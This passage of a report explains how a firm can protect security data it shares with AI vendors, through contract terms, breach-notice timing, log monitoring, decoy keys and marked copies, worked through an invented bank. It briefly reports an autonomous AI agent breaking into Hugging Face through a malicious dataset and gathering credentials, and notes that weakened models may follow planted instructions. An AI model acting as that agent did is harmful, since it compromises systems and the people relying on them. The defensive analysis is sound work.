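The noise added in differentially private training makes a model less accurate. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε was at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorised training text, but the model performed only about as well as GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, it scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

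Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy can reduce accuracy much less. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, reported 87.8% accuracy on a language-understanding test with an ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. That test had only three possible answers per question, so performance could fall more on tasks such as writing or repairing code.

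The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In the earlier example, a bank fine-tuned on 500 traces, 40 of which contained the same password. If ε is 2 for each trace, one trace can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 7.4 (e²), ignoring δ. For the 40 traces together, the limit is e⁸⁰, which is no protection. The bank would have to remove the repeated password first, or treat all traces from one project as a single record and accept more noise. If it doesn't need to train on the traces, leaving them out is simpler and safer.

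### Running an open-weight model in-house

If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own server, no provider would store its prompts and no outside company would need a key to its traces. Data could still leak between the server's users, and agents could still share too much.

Hardware is a large expense for occasional work. Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU server produced about 1,159 tokens per second from MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, when prompts were about 32,000 tokens long. If each of the bank's 2,000 monthly sessions needs 50,000 tokens of output, the server could finish a month's work in about 24 hours and then sit idle. Renting a machine with confidential computing for a day or two may therefore suit the bank better, though the bank would again have to place some trust in a cloud company.

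The bank would also give up the restricted model. To find out how much that matters, it could have both models search an old version of the payment software for flaws it has already patched. The provider would see some source code, but the known flaws would no longer be dangerous on the bank's machines.

### Before and after at the invented bank

The table applies each control to the invented bank and to the attack on Cursor, which went from a vendor's key to old traces, internal tools and finally the extension store.

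| Control | Invented bank before | Invented bank after | Link of the Cursor attack it would have cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less | The vendor keeps full traces for a year | The vendor keeps timings and error codes for 30 days | Copying the traces, most of which were from 2025 |
| Removing secrets at the start | The database password appears in a file and in traces | The file contains a reference, and a filter replaces known secrets | The step from the traces to internal tools, if the filter caught every working credential |
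| Limited keys | A permanent key opens every trace | A one-hour key opens one day's folder from one network | Use of the vendor's key from elsewhere; similar limits on internal credentials might have protected the tools and the extension store |
| Separate storage | The supplier and vendor share a store | Each has its own | None, because Cursor used the bucket to share data with Fireworks |
| Customer-managed encryption key | The cloud company controls the key | The bank can disable the key | Probably none, because the stolen key allowed its user to read the files |
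| Confidential computing | The operator of a rented server can read its memory | The hardware encrypts the memory | None, because the attacker copied stored files |
| Differential privacy | The bank doesn't train on its traces | No change | None, because the attacker copied the traces themselves |
| In-house hosting | A provider runs the model | An open-weight model runs at the bank for work that doesn't need the restricted one | Theft of the vendor's key, because Cursor would not have issued one |

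If the invented bank continues to use the restricted model, none of these controls will shorten the time the provider keeps the code and the 40 flaws.

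## Contract terms for partner data

Technical controls can do little about a copy that a provider is entitled to keep, but a contract can set when the provider must delete it, who else may see it, and how soon the provider must tell the owner about a theft. Standard contracts often handle security data poorly because lawyers wrote many of their terms with personal data in mind.

### What the law already requires

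Several laws set minimum contract terms, depending on the data and the customer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when one organisation handles personal data on another's behalf. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology services to EU financial firms. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a "business associate agreement" with any vendor that handles patients' data for a hospital or insurer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written a clause for contracts that involve large language models.

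| Rule | Data it covers | How soon the vendor must report a leak | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 33 | Personal data | "Without undue delay"; the customer then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator | Has applied since 2018; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the customer 96 hours |
| DORA, Article 30 | Any data in the service | The contract sets the period | Has applied since January 2025 |
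| HIPAA agreement | Identifiable health data | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | In force; regulators proposed stricter security rules in January 2025 |
| GSA clause | Government data that a language model processes | 72 hours after discovery, in the June 2026 draft | In effect since 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |

GSA published the June draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026). It then issued the clause as a deviation, which lets an agency use new terms before it finishes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the version in force includes changes that industry groups had requested. The terms below come from the June draft, so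 a contractor has to check them against the version in force.

The invented bank's list of 40 flaws contains no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't protect it. If the bank is in the EU, DORA protects the list, because Article 30 requires contract terms on the confidentiality of data, whether or not it is personal. The article has a short list of terms for every technology contract and a longer one for services that support a "critical or important function". Payments would be hard to classify as anything else, so the bank should assume that the longer list of terms applies to the search for flaws.

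### What counts as confidential

Many confidentiality clauses protect information that one party "discloses" to the other and marks as confidential. The bank discloses its payment module to the provider, but the provider's own model generates the list of flaws, and no one marks the agent traces as confidential. The provider could argue that the clause covers neither the list nor the traces.

GSA's June draft avoids this problem by treating both inputs and outputs as government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists responses, analyses, metadata and synthetic data among the outputs. The contractor keeps its own "Background Data", such as an existing knowledge base, even if the model draws on it.

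The invented bank could borrow this structure and define its confidential information as:

- the code, documents and prompts it sends
- every answer, including suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed
- agent traces, and metadata such as a misuse classifier's scores
- search indexes and vectors computed from any of these
- the weights of any model fine-tuned on them

Most confidentiality clauses exempt information that the recipient develops independently. That exemption is fair, since the provider may find the same flaw in an open-source component on its own. The bank should ask that the provider be able to show from its records that it found the flaw independently.

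Some contracts also contain a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they happen to remember. A provider might claim that a trained model remembers in the same way, so the bank should strike the clause or exclude models from it.

The duty of confidentiality should last as long as the information stays secret. A three-year limit suits a marketing plan, but a bank may run the same payment module for twenty years.

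### Permitted uses and training

If a contract lets a vendor use data "to provide and improve the service", the vendor can argue that this covers training, evaluations and giving examples to a company that grades answers. GSA's June draft is stricter. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft bars the contractor from using government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model, including a third party's. The contractor also can't use the data for its marketing or strategy, sell or license it, or pass it to anyone the contract doesn't authorise.

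An exception for "de-identified" data can undo a ban on training. Under many definitions, data is de-identified if it can't be linked to a person. Source code mostly meets that test already, so a vendor with this exception could train on a customer's payment module unchanged. The exception should also require the vendor to remove anything that reveals the customer's systems.

For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR requires the vendor to follow the customer's documented instructions. A vendor that decides its own purposes for the data takes on the legal duties of a controller, the organisation responsible for the data. Regulators can then punish the vendor, but that doesn't remove the data from a model, so the contract has to specify what happens to a model trained in breach of it. The contract could require deletion, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made the photo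 app Everalbum delete models built from users' pictures without proper consent. A vendor might agree to delete a small fine-tuned model, but is unlikely to agree to delete its main product.

The bank may also need permission from the supplier that wrote part of its payment software, because the supplier's licence may forbid showing the source code to anyone else. If so, the bank leaks the supplier's data when its agent sends that code to an AI provider, even if the bank's contract with the provider is good.

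### Subprocessors and changes of model

The GDPR lets a customer approve each subprocessor individually or give general permission, and the vendor stays liable if a subprocessor fails in its duties. With general permission, the vendor has to announce changes so that the customer can object, but in many contracts an objecting customer's only remedy is to leave. If the notice period is 15 days and moving to another vendor takes three months, the customer can't leave before the change takes effect. The bank could ask that the new subprocessor receive none of its data while an objection is open.

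GSA's draft requires contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model or a company in the supply chain. The same requirement could have addressed Forrester's concern about a vendor switching overnight to a model that retains data longer. The draft also requires contractors to report within seven days any change they identify that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Such a change could lead to leaks because a weakened model may follow planted instructions more readily.

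Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers' contracts, like GSA's clause, combine notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. The invented bank could then check whether the new model copies passwords into its answers before giving it the payment code.

The June draft is weaker on naming the companies involved. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a contractor has 120 days from the start of work to disclose its models and the companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide them, unless the contract sets another date. If the bank accepted that term and patched its flaws in 90 days, it might not learn which companies had held the details until a month after the flaws were fixed, so it should get the list before it sends anything.

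The draft also requires the main contractor either to pass duties down the supply chain, with separate terms for each of those four roles, or to collect attestations from each company that it has put the requirements in place. Pullin and colleagues object that some of these companies have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

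PSC has a good case here. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download never receives the customer's prompts, so its promise to delete them would protect nothing. It could still have planted a hidden behaviour in the model, but confidentiality terms are a poor way to detect one. The invented bank should impose its terms on every company that can reach its data, and no others.

### Retention and proof of deletion

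A clause such as "The vendor will delete customer data on termination" doesn't limit how long the vendor can keep data during the contract, which may run for years. Article 28 of the GDPR likewise requires deletion or return, at the customer's choice, when the service ends, and leaves limits during the service to more general rules. A usable clause sets a deadline in days for deleting each kind of copy, including backups, search indexes and evaluation datasets, and specifies when the count starts. If the vendor needs an exception, for instance to keep flagged prompts longer, the clause should state it and set a limit on it.

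A promise of zero retention should list the product features it covers, because of mismatches like the one between Notion and Fireworks.

GSA's draft requires secure deletion at the end of the contract and a written certificate. The certificate doesn't prove that the vendor deleted the data, though a false one makes a later claim against the vendor easier. The bank can ask for stronger evidence: the log of the deletion job, a record that the vendor destroyed the encryption key, and a chance to check that requests for a few deleted traces by their identifiers return nothing. Even this evidence can't rule out that an engineer exported a copy.

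After a break-in, deletion can also destroy evidence. Notion could identify its customers' chats only because Fireworks still had a copy of the affected data. The contract should therefore require the vendor to isolate the affected data, give the owner a copy, and delete its own copy only when the owner agrees.

### Security duties

If a contract requires only "reasonable" or "industry-standard" measures, the two sides can argue after a theft about what those words mean. An audit certificate is more specific, but it covers only the systems the auditor examined. The second intruder at Fireworks, for example, got in through development machines, which an audit might not cover. David suggests asking an AI vendor what data it holds and what else it can reach, and the contract can include the answers.

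The hypothetical bank's contract could require its monitoring vendor to make every key expire within an hour, keep the bank's traces in a separate store, and keep customer data off any development machine that lacks the same protection as the vendor's main service. The bank can check whether the vendor meets each of these requirements.

The June draft goes further by requiring "eyes off" handling. Software must process government data without human review, access controls must prevent staff from viewing it, and maintenance must not expose it. The contractor must also separate government data from other customers' data. Anthropic's default arrangement, which lets approved reviewers open flagged prompts, would be hard to reconcile with these terms. "Eyes off" handling also slows support, because an engineer who can't see the failing prompt has to guess what went wrong.

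### How soon the vendor must give notice

Fireworks' dates show that a company could meet a 72-hour notice deadline and still warn its partner too late to prevent a theft. Fireworks found misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October, somebody used stolen credentials to read Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Without the times of day, we know only that the warning came between 48 and 96 hours after the discovery. If it came at an earlier hour of the day than the discovery, it met a 72-hour deadline, but the data had been read at least a day before.

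How soon a customer hears of a breach depends heavily on which event starts the notice period. A vendor may promise notice within 72 hours of a "confirmed breach of customer data", which comes later than the first sign of an intruder. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that someone had used the credentials to access Uber's account, and that Uber's investigation found on 13 October that the data included personal information.

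| What starts a 72-hour clock | Date in the Uber case | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor finds misuse of its own credentials | 6 October | 9 October |
| The vendor knows that someone used them on the customer's account | 9 October at the latest | 12 October |
| An investigation confirms access to personal data | 13 October | 16 October |

All three deadlines fall after the theft. To prevent it, the notice period plus the time the owner needs to cut the connection had to be shorter than the gap between discovery and theft. That gap was somewhere between zero and 48 hours. Suppose that the discovery was equally likely at any time on 6 October and the theft at any time on 7 October, that the vendor uses its full notice period, and that the owner needs one hour to act. For a total delay of *t* hours, the chance of cutting the connection in time is then

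1 − t² / 1,152 if *t* is at most 24, and (48 − t)² / 1,152 if *t* is between 24 and 48

| Duty after the vendor finds misuse | Total delay | Chance of acting before the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor itself cuts the connection within 1 hour | 1 hour | More than 99% |
| Notice within 4 hours | 5 hours | 98% |
| Notice within 12 hours | 13 hours | 85% |
| Notice within 24 hours | 25 hours | 46% |
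| Notice within 48 or 72 hours | 49 or 73 hours | 0% |

These figures apply to one theft and aren't general success rates. They also assume that Fireworks knew on 6 October that the intruder could reach Uber's storage, but it may not have. That uncertainty is the argument for a duty to warn on suspicion. The vendor would have to tell every customer whose keys or data the compromised credentials might reach, and determine later who was affected.

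Braintrust came close to this in May, when it emailed a warning to all its customers a day after finding a break-in, before it knew whose keys the attacker had taken. According to SecurityWeek, the email also listed technical signs of the attack to look for.

A notification deadline cannot prevent a theft that the vendor discovers only afterward, but an early warning is still useful when the stolen data contains secrets, as Cursor's traces did.

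Delays add up along a chain of vendors. If the invented bank's monitoring vendor and the vendor's cloud company each have 72 hours to report a breach, the bank may not hear until six days after the cloud company discovers it. According to OpenAI, its supplier Mixpanel discovered a breach on 9 November 2025. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. The bank's contract could require every subprocessor to warn the bank directly.

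Under DORA, EU financial firms such as banks must send their regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A one-paragraph notice from the vendor hardly gives them enough information to do that properly. The clause should therefore require the notice to state which keys and stores the intruder could reach and from what date, which addresses the intruder used, and what the vendor doesn't know yet.

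The June draft adds a useful requirement that the contractor report within 72 hours if it learns that any company in the supply chain isn't following the clause, even if there has been no break-in. A vendor under the same duty would have to tell its customer if it discovered it was storing data it had promised not to store.

### A right to cut access at once

An owner can usually revoke its own keys at any time, but its contract may make that expensive. The owner may have promised the vendor a minimum payment, or agreed to give it 30 days to fix a fault before ending the agreement. If a manager has to ask a lawyer before revoking the keys, data may keep leaking for hours.

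The hypothetical bank should have the right to suspend all access on reasonable suspicion, without paying a fee or ending the contract. The vendor should also have to disable the bank's keys on its side and confirm which ones it has disabled. For systems the bank can't do without, DORA's longer list requires an exit plan and a transition period during which the vendor keeps providing the service. A transition period can conflict with an immediate cut-off, so the contract should let the bank choose between them.

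Warnings sent on suspicion will often be false alarms. Suppose suspending the monitoring vendor for a day costs the bank $20,000, and a leak of its traces would cost $12 million. If suspension prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 600. If it prevents only a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 1 in 150. The bank can therefore tolerate many false alarms, although staff who have seen fifty of them may stop reacting.

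### Access to logs and audits

The bank needs the vendor's access logs to find out who opened the bank's traces on a particular night, because an annual audit report doesn't include that information. The contract has to specify which events the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how quickly it hands them over.

The second Fireworks break-in shows why the log retention period matters. The intruder reached the development machines on 24 October, and Fireworks notified customers on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A vendor that deleted its logs after 14 days would have lost the record of the intrusion on 7 November, two days before customers knew to ask for it. GSA's draft requires logs to be preserved for 90 days after an incident. A contract needs both this requirement and a minimum retention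 period for normal operations, because logs may be deleted before anyone discovers an incident.

Under GSA's draft, audit logs must track processing without capturing the government's data, which keeps the log from becoming another copy that can leak. But such a log can show only that someone opened a trace, not whether the trace contained a password, so the owner has to keep its own record linking each trace's identifier to the trace's contents.

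Article 28 of the GDPR gives customers a right to audits and inspections. DORA's longer list goes further and gives the bank and its regulator "unrestricted" rights of access, inspection and audit. A HIPAA agreement has to give the US health department access to the vendor's records, but it doesn't have to give the hospital access. A vendor like Fireworks, with more than 10,000 customers, can't let them all inspect its offices, and an inspector from one customer might see another's data. Several customers can share an auditor instead, as long as each keeps the right to investigate an incident of its own.

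### Court demands

Most contracts let a vendor disclose data "as required by law". Unless the contract adds further terms, the vendor can hand over the owner's data without challenging the legal demand, and can tell the owner afterwards or not at all.

The clause should require the vendor to tell the owner before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids such notice. It should also require the vendor to refer the court to the owner where possible, hand over no more than the order covers, and ask for confidential treatment. For personal data, the GDPR already requires advance notice of some legal demands. Under a preservation order like the one in the New York Times case, the vendor should store the preserved copies separately, use them only to comply with the order, and delete them when the order ends.

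A contract can't override a court order. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must produce data it controls in response to a valid order, even if the data is in Europe. GSA's June draft addresses the risk of foreign orders by steering contractors toward models from operators that no foreign government can compel to disclose government data. The invented bank can't demand the same protection from an American provider with offices around the world, but it can keep the encryption keys for stored records, so that a court would have to go to the bank for readable text.

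### Publication of vulnerabilities

Twelve of the bank's 40 flaws are in its supplier's code, which other banks also run. A blanket duty of secrecy would let the supplier delay repairs indefinitely and forbid the bank to warn anyone. If the bank and supplier agree on no terms, either may publish too early.

The contract should specify who may receive details of a flaw, when the supplier must patch it and what happens if the supplier misses that deadline. The supplier could have 30 days for a small fix and 90 for a large one. If attackers begin using the flaw, the parties need a much shorter deadline and the right to publish a workaround at once. The supplier should also promise not to sue the bank for testing the software or reporting what it finds, because some software licences forbid both.

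The contract should also bar the AI provider from reporting the bank's findings to anyone, even if it means well, unless the bank agrees. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover those findings.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A confidentiality clause should exempt these reports so that the supplier can obey the law without breaching the contract.

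### What three providers offer

The table compares standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025. Providers revise these terms and large customers negotiate their own, so a buyer has to check each entry against the contract it is offered.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | Only if the customer agrees | Not allowed under the commercial terms | Only with the customer's permission or instruction |
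| New subprocessors | General permission, with a published list and a right to object | General permission, with a published list and a right to object | 30 days' notice; a customer that objects can end the contract |
| Notice of a breach | Without undue delay, for personal data | Without undue delay, for personal data | Promptly and without undue delay, for all customer data |
| General cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |

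OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar terms on training but different terms on breach notice. OpenAI and Anthropic promised notice in a data processing addendum about personal data, so a customer whose list of security flaws was stolen would have to look elsewhere in the contract for a duty to report the theft. Google promised notice for any data the customer had stored or sent.

All three caps depend on what the customer pays, which has little to do with how much the customer could lose. The caps have exceptions, which may or may not include a breach of confidentiality. The terms also exclude many indirect losses, such as lost profits.

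Zava wants private buyers to borrow from GSA's clause but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A small company may have to accept the standard terms, but it can still choose between providers and decide what data to send.

### Who pays for a leak

Suppose the invented bank pays its monitoring vendor $200,000 a year, and thieves steal the traces from the vendor. The bank spends $1.5 million on the investigation and new keys, spends $2.5 million on emergency patches, and loses $8 million in fraudulent transfers, for a total of $12 million.

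| Cap on the vendor's liability (invented bank) | The vendor pays at most | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $200,000 | 1.7% |
| Ten years' fees | $2 million | 17% |
| A fixed $10 million for data breaches | $10 million | 83% |

A high liability cap helps the bank only if the vendor can pay. If the vendor has few assets and only $5 million in insurance, the bank may never collect more than that, so the contract should require the vendor to carry a minimum amount of insurance and provide proof of it each year.

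The vendor might also call the $8 million an indirect loss and refuse to pay any of it. To avoid that dispute, the contract can list the costs that count as direct: investigation, new keys, emergency patches, fraud, notices to the people affected, and help for them, such as the free credit monitoring Uber is offering.

GSA's draft caps a different liability. According to Pullin and colleagues, a contractor terminated for breaking the clause's rules on unbiased AI would be liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to a percentage of the contract's value. Losing data does not trigger this liability, so an agency that suffers a leak would have to rely on its other remedies.

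### The limits of a contract

A fair criticism of long security contracts is that payment can't make leaked data secret again. The bank's $10 million would arrive after months or years of dispute, while a thief can use the list of flaws the same evening. Contracts also don't bind criminal groups, and a vendor that has signed one may still keep data it promised to delete.

But a contract also changes what the vendor does before the theft. Suppose the invented vendor could buy a control for $50,000 a year that lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 2%. With a cap of $200,000, the control saves it an average of $2,000 a year in payments to the bank, so the contract gives it almost no reason to buy. With a cap of $10 million, the saving is $100,000. Low caps give the vendor more reason to buy when many customers have them, because one break-in can affect them all. If 100 customers would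 each claim $200,000, the control saves an average of $200,000 a year. The vendor may also fear losing those customers, whatever their contracts allow them to claim.

This incentive is weakest where the vendor can't tell how likely a leak is, or would go bankrupt before paying. Terms that require a specific action don't depend on such estimates. If traces are deleted after 30 days, a thief finds one month of them instead of twelve. A four-hour warning may let the bank close the connection in time, and a duty to preserve logs can help it find out which of its 40 flaws the thief has read and patch those first.

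If the hypothetical bank can win only a few changes, it should ask for these before a higher liability cap: a warning when the vendor suspects a leak, the right to suspend access, deletion of data after 30 days, and preservation of logs. These terms also cost the vendor less than a higher cap, so the bank is more likely to get them.

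## Detecting a leak from logs, decoys and marked copies

A vendor can warn an owner about a leak only after somebody notices it. The evidence is usually in logs, the records that computers keep of who did what and when. An owner can also plant fake secrets that raise an alarm when a thief tries them, or give each partner a slightly different copy of the data and so trace a leaked copy to the partner that received it.

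### Which records show a leak

When a program reads a file from cloud storage, the storage service can log the access key used, the file, the time, the network address and the amount of data read. Amazon's storage service doesn't log individual reads unless the customer switches this on. The hypothetical bank has to do that before a theft, because nobody can reconstruct the missing entries later.

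| Record | What may point to a leak | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from storage | Far more files than usual, or old files that nobody normally opens | Whoever owns the storage account |
| Use of an encryption key | Many requests to decrypt data in a short time | The owner, if it manages the key |
| Use of an AI model's API key | A sudden rise in requests or charges | The provider and the customer |
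| Staff access at a vendor | An employee's account opening a customer's data for no known task | The vendor |
| Network traffic | A large transfer to an unfamiliar address | Whoever runs the machines |

Charges are the easiest of these to watch. Greig quotes Mandiant's finding that reselling stolen AI access can cause large spikes in charges within hours, whereas mining cryptocurrency on a victim's machines raises the bill gradually. A spending alert won't catch a thief who only reads data.

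Uber owned the storage that held its drivers' licences, so it could log the reads itself. Notion's transcripts were on Fireworks' systems, and Notion could learn of the theft only from Fireworks. Because Fireworks had promised not to keep the data, Notion had no reason to ask Fireworks for logs of reads earlier.

The invented bank depends on its monitoring vendor in the same way, so its contract should give it access to the vendor's logs. It could instead keep the traces in its own storage and let the vendor read them there. The bank would then have the logs, but it would have to give the vendor a key, and intruders used stolen credentials of that kind to get into the storage at Uber and Cursor. Either way, the logs belong in a separate account, where an intruder who gets into the storage can't delete them.

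### Why Uber's alerts stayed silent

Uber's cloud security team was responsible for monitoring the storage area that held the driver's licences. Uber said the team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials" (Delgado, 2026, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*). Lazzaroni writes that the intruder came in by routes Uber had already approved for its provider.

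Simple alert rules flag requests that fail a permission check, such as those made with a wrong password, a revoked key, or a key that doesn't cover the requested file. Someone with the vendor's working credentials doesn't trigger these rules, because the storage service can't identify who is using them.

Monitoring software can also record the networks, hours and number of files read that are normal for each key, and raise an alert when the key's use departs from this pattern. Delgado recommends alerts for new locations, unusual volumes and data the vendor doesn't routinely access. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* also suggests watching for bulk downloads and access outside working hours.

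This advice is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have caught the theft from Uber, because Uber hasn't published how the intruder's reads compared with the provider's usual ones. If the provider read the whole collection for every job, a thief copying it all might have looked like another job, but if the provider normally read only new licences, reads of old ones should have stood out.

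A patient thief can also stay within the normal range. The invented bank produces about 66 traces a day, and its vendor reads each one once. If the bank sets an alert for more than 200 reads a day with the vendor's key, a thief who copies the full year's 24,000 traces at once will trigger it. A thief who copies 130 a day will not, and will have them all in about six months. If the bank keeps only the latest month's 2,000 traces, the slow method takes 15 days but yields far fewer traces.

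The comparison can also miss a thief who was already inside when the software built its baseline of normal activity, because the baseline then includes the theft.

### One thousand false alerts a day

Suppose the invented bank's systems log one million reads a day, and its monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day

If the software raises about 1,000 false alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them takes about 83 hours of work every day. Suppose a thief reads 200 files in one day and the software flags 90% of those reads. That day's list has 180 real alerts among about 1,180, or 15%. On every other day, all the alerts are false, and an analyst who has closed thousands of them may well close the real ones too.

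The bank could judge each key's activity by the hour instead of read by read. Twenty keys give 480 hourly summaries a day, and the same 0.1% error rate then produces about one false alert every two days. This works well against bulk copying, but it misses a thief who takes a single file, because one read barely changes the hourly total.

Requiring two signs together also reduces false alarms. If 0.1% of a million harmless reads a day come from an unfamiliar network and 1% fall in an unusually busy period, and the two signs are unrelated, only 10 reads a day show both. In practice the signs are often related. For example, when the vendor moves to a new data centre, its address changes and it may copy everything again on the same day.

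In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The system collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by connecting security signals that a language model had separated from everyday noise. It then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days.

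The disclosure doesn't give the number of false alerts, so it is hard to know how well the system works in an ordinary week. Hugging Face changed its alerting afterwards so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, though the company doesn't say so.

Logs from an attack are themselves security data, since they can contain working credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the credentials never left the company. The invented bank should have such a model ready before an incident, in case its usual provider refuses the work.

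A thief with a fast connection can copy the bank's traces for the year in a few minutes, so even a quick human response may come too late. The software should suspend the key automatically, but only for very large reads, because each false alarm interrupts the vendor's work.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake record or secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Security companies also call it a honeytoken. The invented bank could plant one as follows.

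1. It creates an access key in its own cloud account and gives the key no permissions.
2. It puts the key in an agent trace, where a real one might appear.
3. It sets an alert for any attempt to use the key.
4. It records which copy of the data contains which decoy.

If the alert goes off, the bank learns that someone has read that copy and tried the key, and it gets the network address the attempt came from. The alert comes from the bank's own account, so it works even if the thief took the traces from the vendor and the vendor hasn't noticed.

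Let *f* be the share of records that the thief copies, *q* the chance that the thief tries a decoy after copying it, and *n* the number of decoys. A single decoy gives the thief away with probability *f* × *q*, so if the decoys are independent, the chance that at least one does is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Number of decoys | Thief copies 20% of records | Thief copies everything |
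|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% |
| 150 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Where the decoys are placed matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the traces fill five equal folders and the thief copies one at random. If all 50 decoys are in one folder, the thief misses them four times out of five, so the chance of detection is only 20%. With ten decoys in each folder, the chance is 65%.

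The value of *q* is a guess, and it depends on what the thief wants. A thief who plans to resell keys will try most of them, probably automatically. In 2023, researchers at Unit 42 described attackers who used Amazon keys within five minutes of the keys appearing on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A spy interested in the payment software might never try a key.

A careful thief may also recognise the decoys, perhaps because they all belong to the same unused account. If there is a 30% chance that the thief spots the pattern and avoids every decoy, the 64% falls to about 45%, and adding more decoys cannot raise it above 70%. The bank should therefore vary the decoys' accounts, names and formats.

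Decoys occasionally cause false alarms. Some secret scanners test each key they find by trying it, and the bank's own coding agent might do the same while searching for flaws. The filter that strips secrets from traces before they leave a developer's machine would also remove the decoys, unless the bank adds them after filtering or sets the filter to leave them in.

A decoy credential in Cursor's stolen traces might have raised an alarm when the intruder began trying the credentials, before the attack reached the extension store. It could not have prevented the copying of the traces, because a decoy raises an alarm only when somebody uses it.

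### Copies that identify the partner

If three companies have the same list of flaws and it turns up on a criminal forum, the list alone doesn't show which company leaked it. The owner can identify the source if it gave each partner a differently marked copy. In a written report, a mark can be a choice between two phrases with the same meaning, such as "the server rejects" and "the server refuses". Each choice carries one bit, so *b* choices can distinguish 2ᵇ partners. Seven choices give 128 combinations, enough for 100 partners.

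The owner can also use access keys to trace a leak to a partner, with no extra work. If the owner issues a different key to each partner, rather than one shared key, the log shows whose key the thief used.

A mark identifies the leaked copy but doesn't prove who leaked it. Suppose the copy marked for the invented bank's supplier leaks. The supplier may have lost it, but so may the supplier's cloud company, or the bank itself if it kept a duplicate. The bank can avoid that last doubt by storing only the pattern of marks and recreating the marked copy when it needs one.

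Partners who work together can also easily defeat a seven-bit pattern. Suppose partner 3 has the pattern 0000011 and partner 5 has 0000101. When they compare their copies, they find two places where the text differs. By choosing the wording in those places, they can produce 0000001, which belongs to partner 1, or 0000111, which belongs to partner 7, and the owner would then accuse the wrong partner.

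In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that resists such groups.

1. For each place in the document, the owner randomly decides how common a mark should be, then gives it to that share of partners at random.
2. When a copy leaks, the owner compares its marks with each partner's.
3. A partner gains points for each mark in the leaked copy that its own copy also has, and most for the rare ones. It loses points for each mark that its own copy lacks.
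4. The owner accuses any partner whose total passes a set threshold.

Members of the group can choose between their own marks, but they can't keep all their scores low, because in most places they don't know which choice would point to somebody else. The number of marks needed is

length = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here *c* is the largest group the code must withstand, ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent partner, and Tardos rounds the logarithm up to a whole number. For 100 partners, an ε of 1 in 10,000 keeps the chance of any false accusation to about 1%.

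| Largest group of cooperating partners | Marks needed |
|---|---|
| None (each partner acts alone) | 7 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |

Later designs reduced the factor of 100 to about 5 for large groups. But Tardos also proved that the length must grow roughly with the square of the group's size, so no better code will reduce it to a few dozen marks.

A report on 40 flaws has room for far fewer marks than a film or a large collection of images, which can hold thousands. Source code has more room than the report, although each renamed variable or moved line needs testing. The invented bank only needs to tell three outside companies apart, so it doesn't need a long code. Its bigger problem is that a thief can ask an AI model to rewrite the report, which would remove any mark that depends on wording. A different decoy key in each partner's copy would probably survive, because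 a rewrite without the keys would be of little use to the thief.

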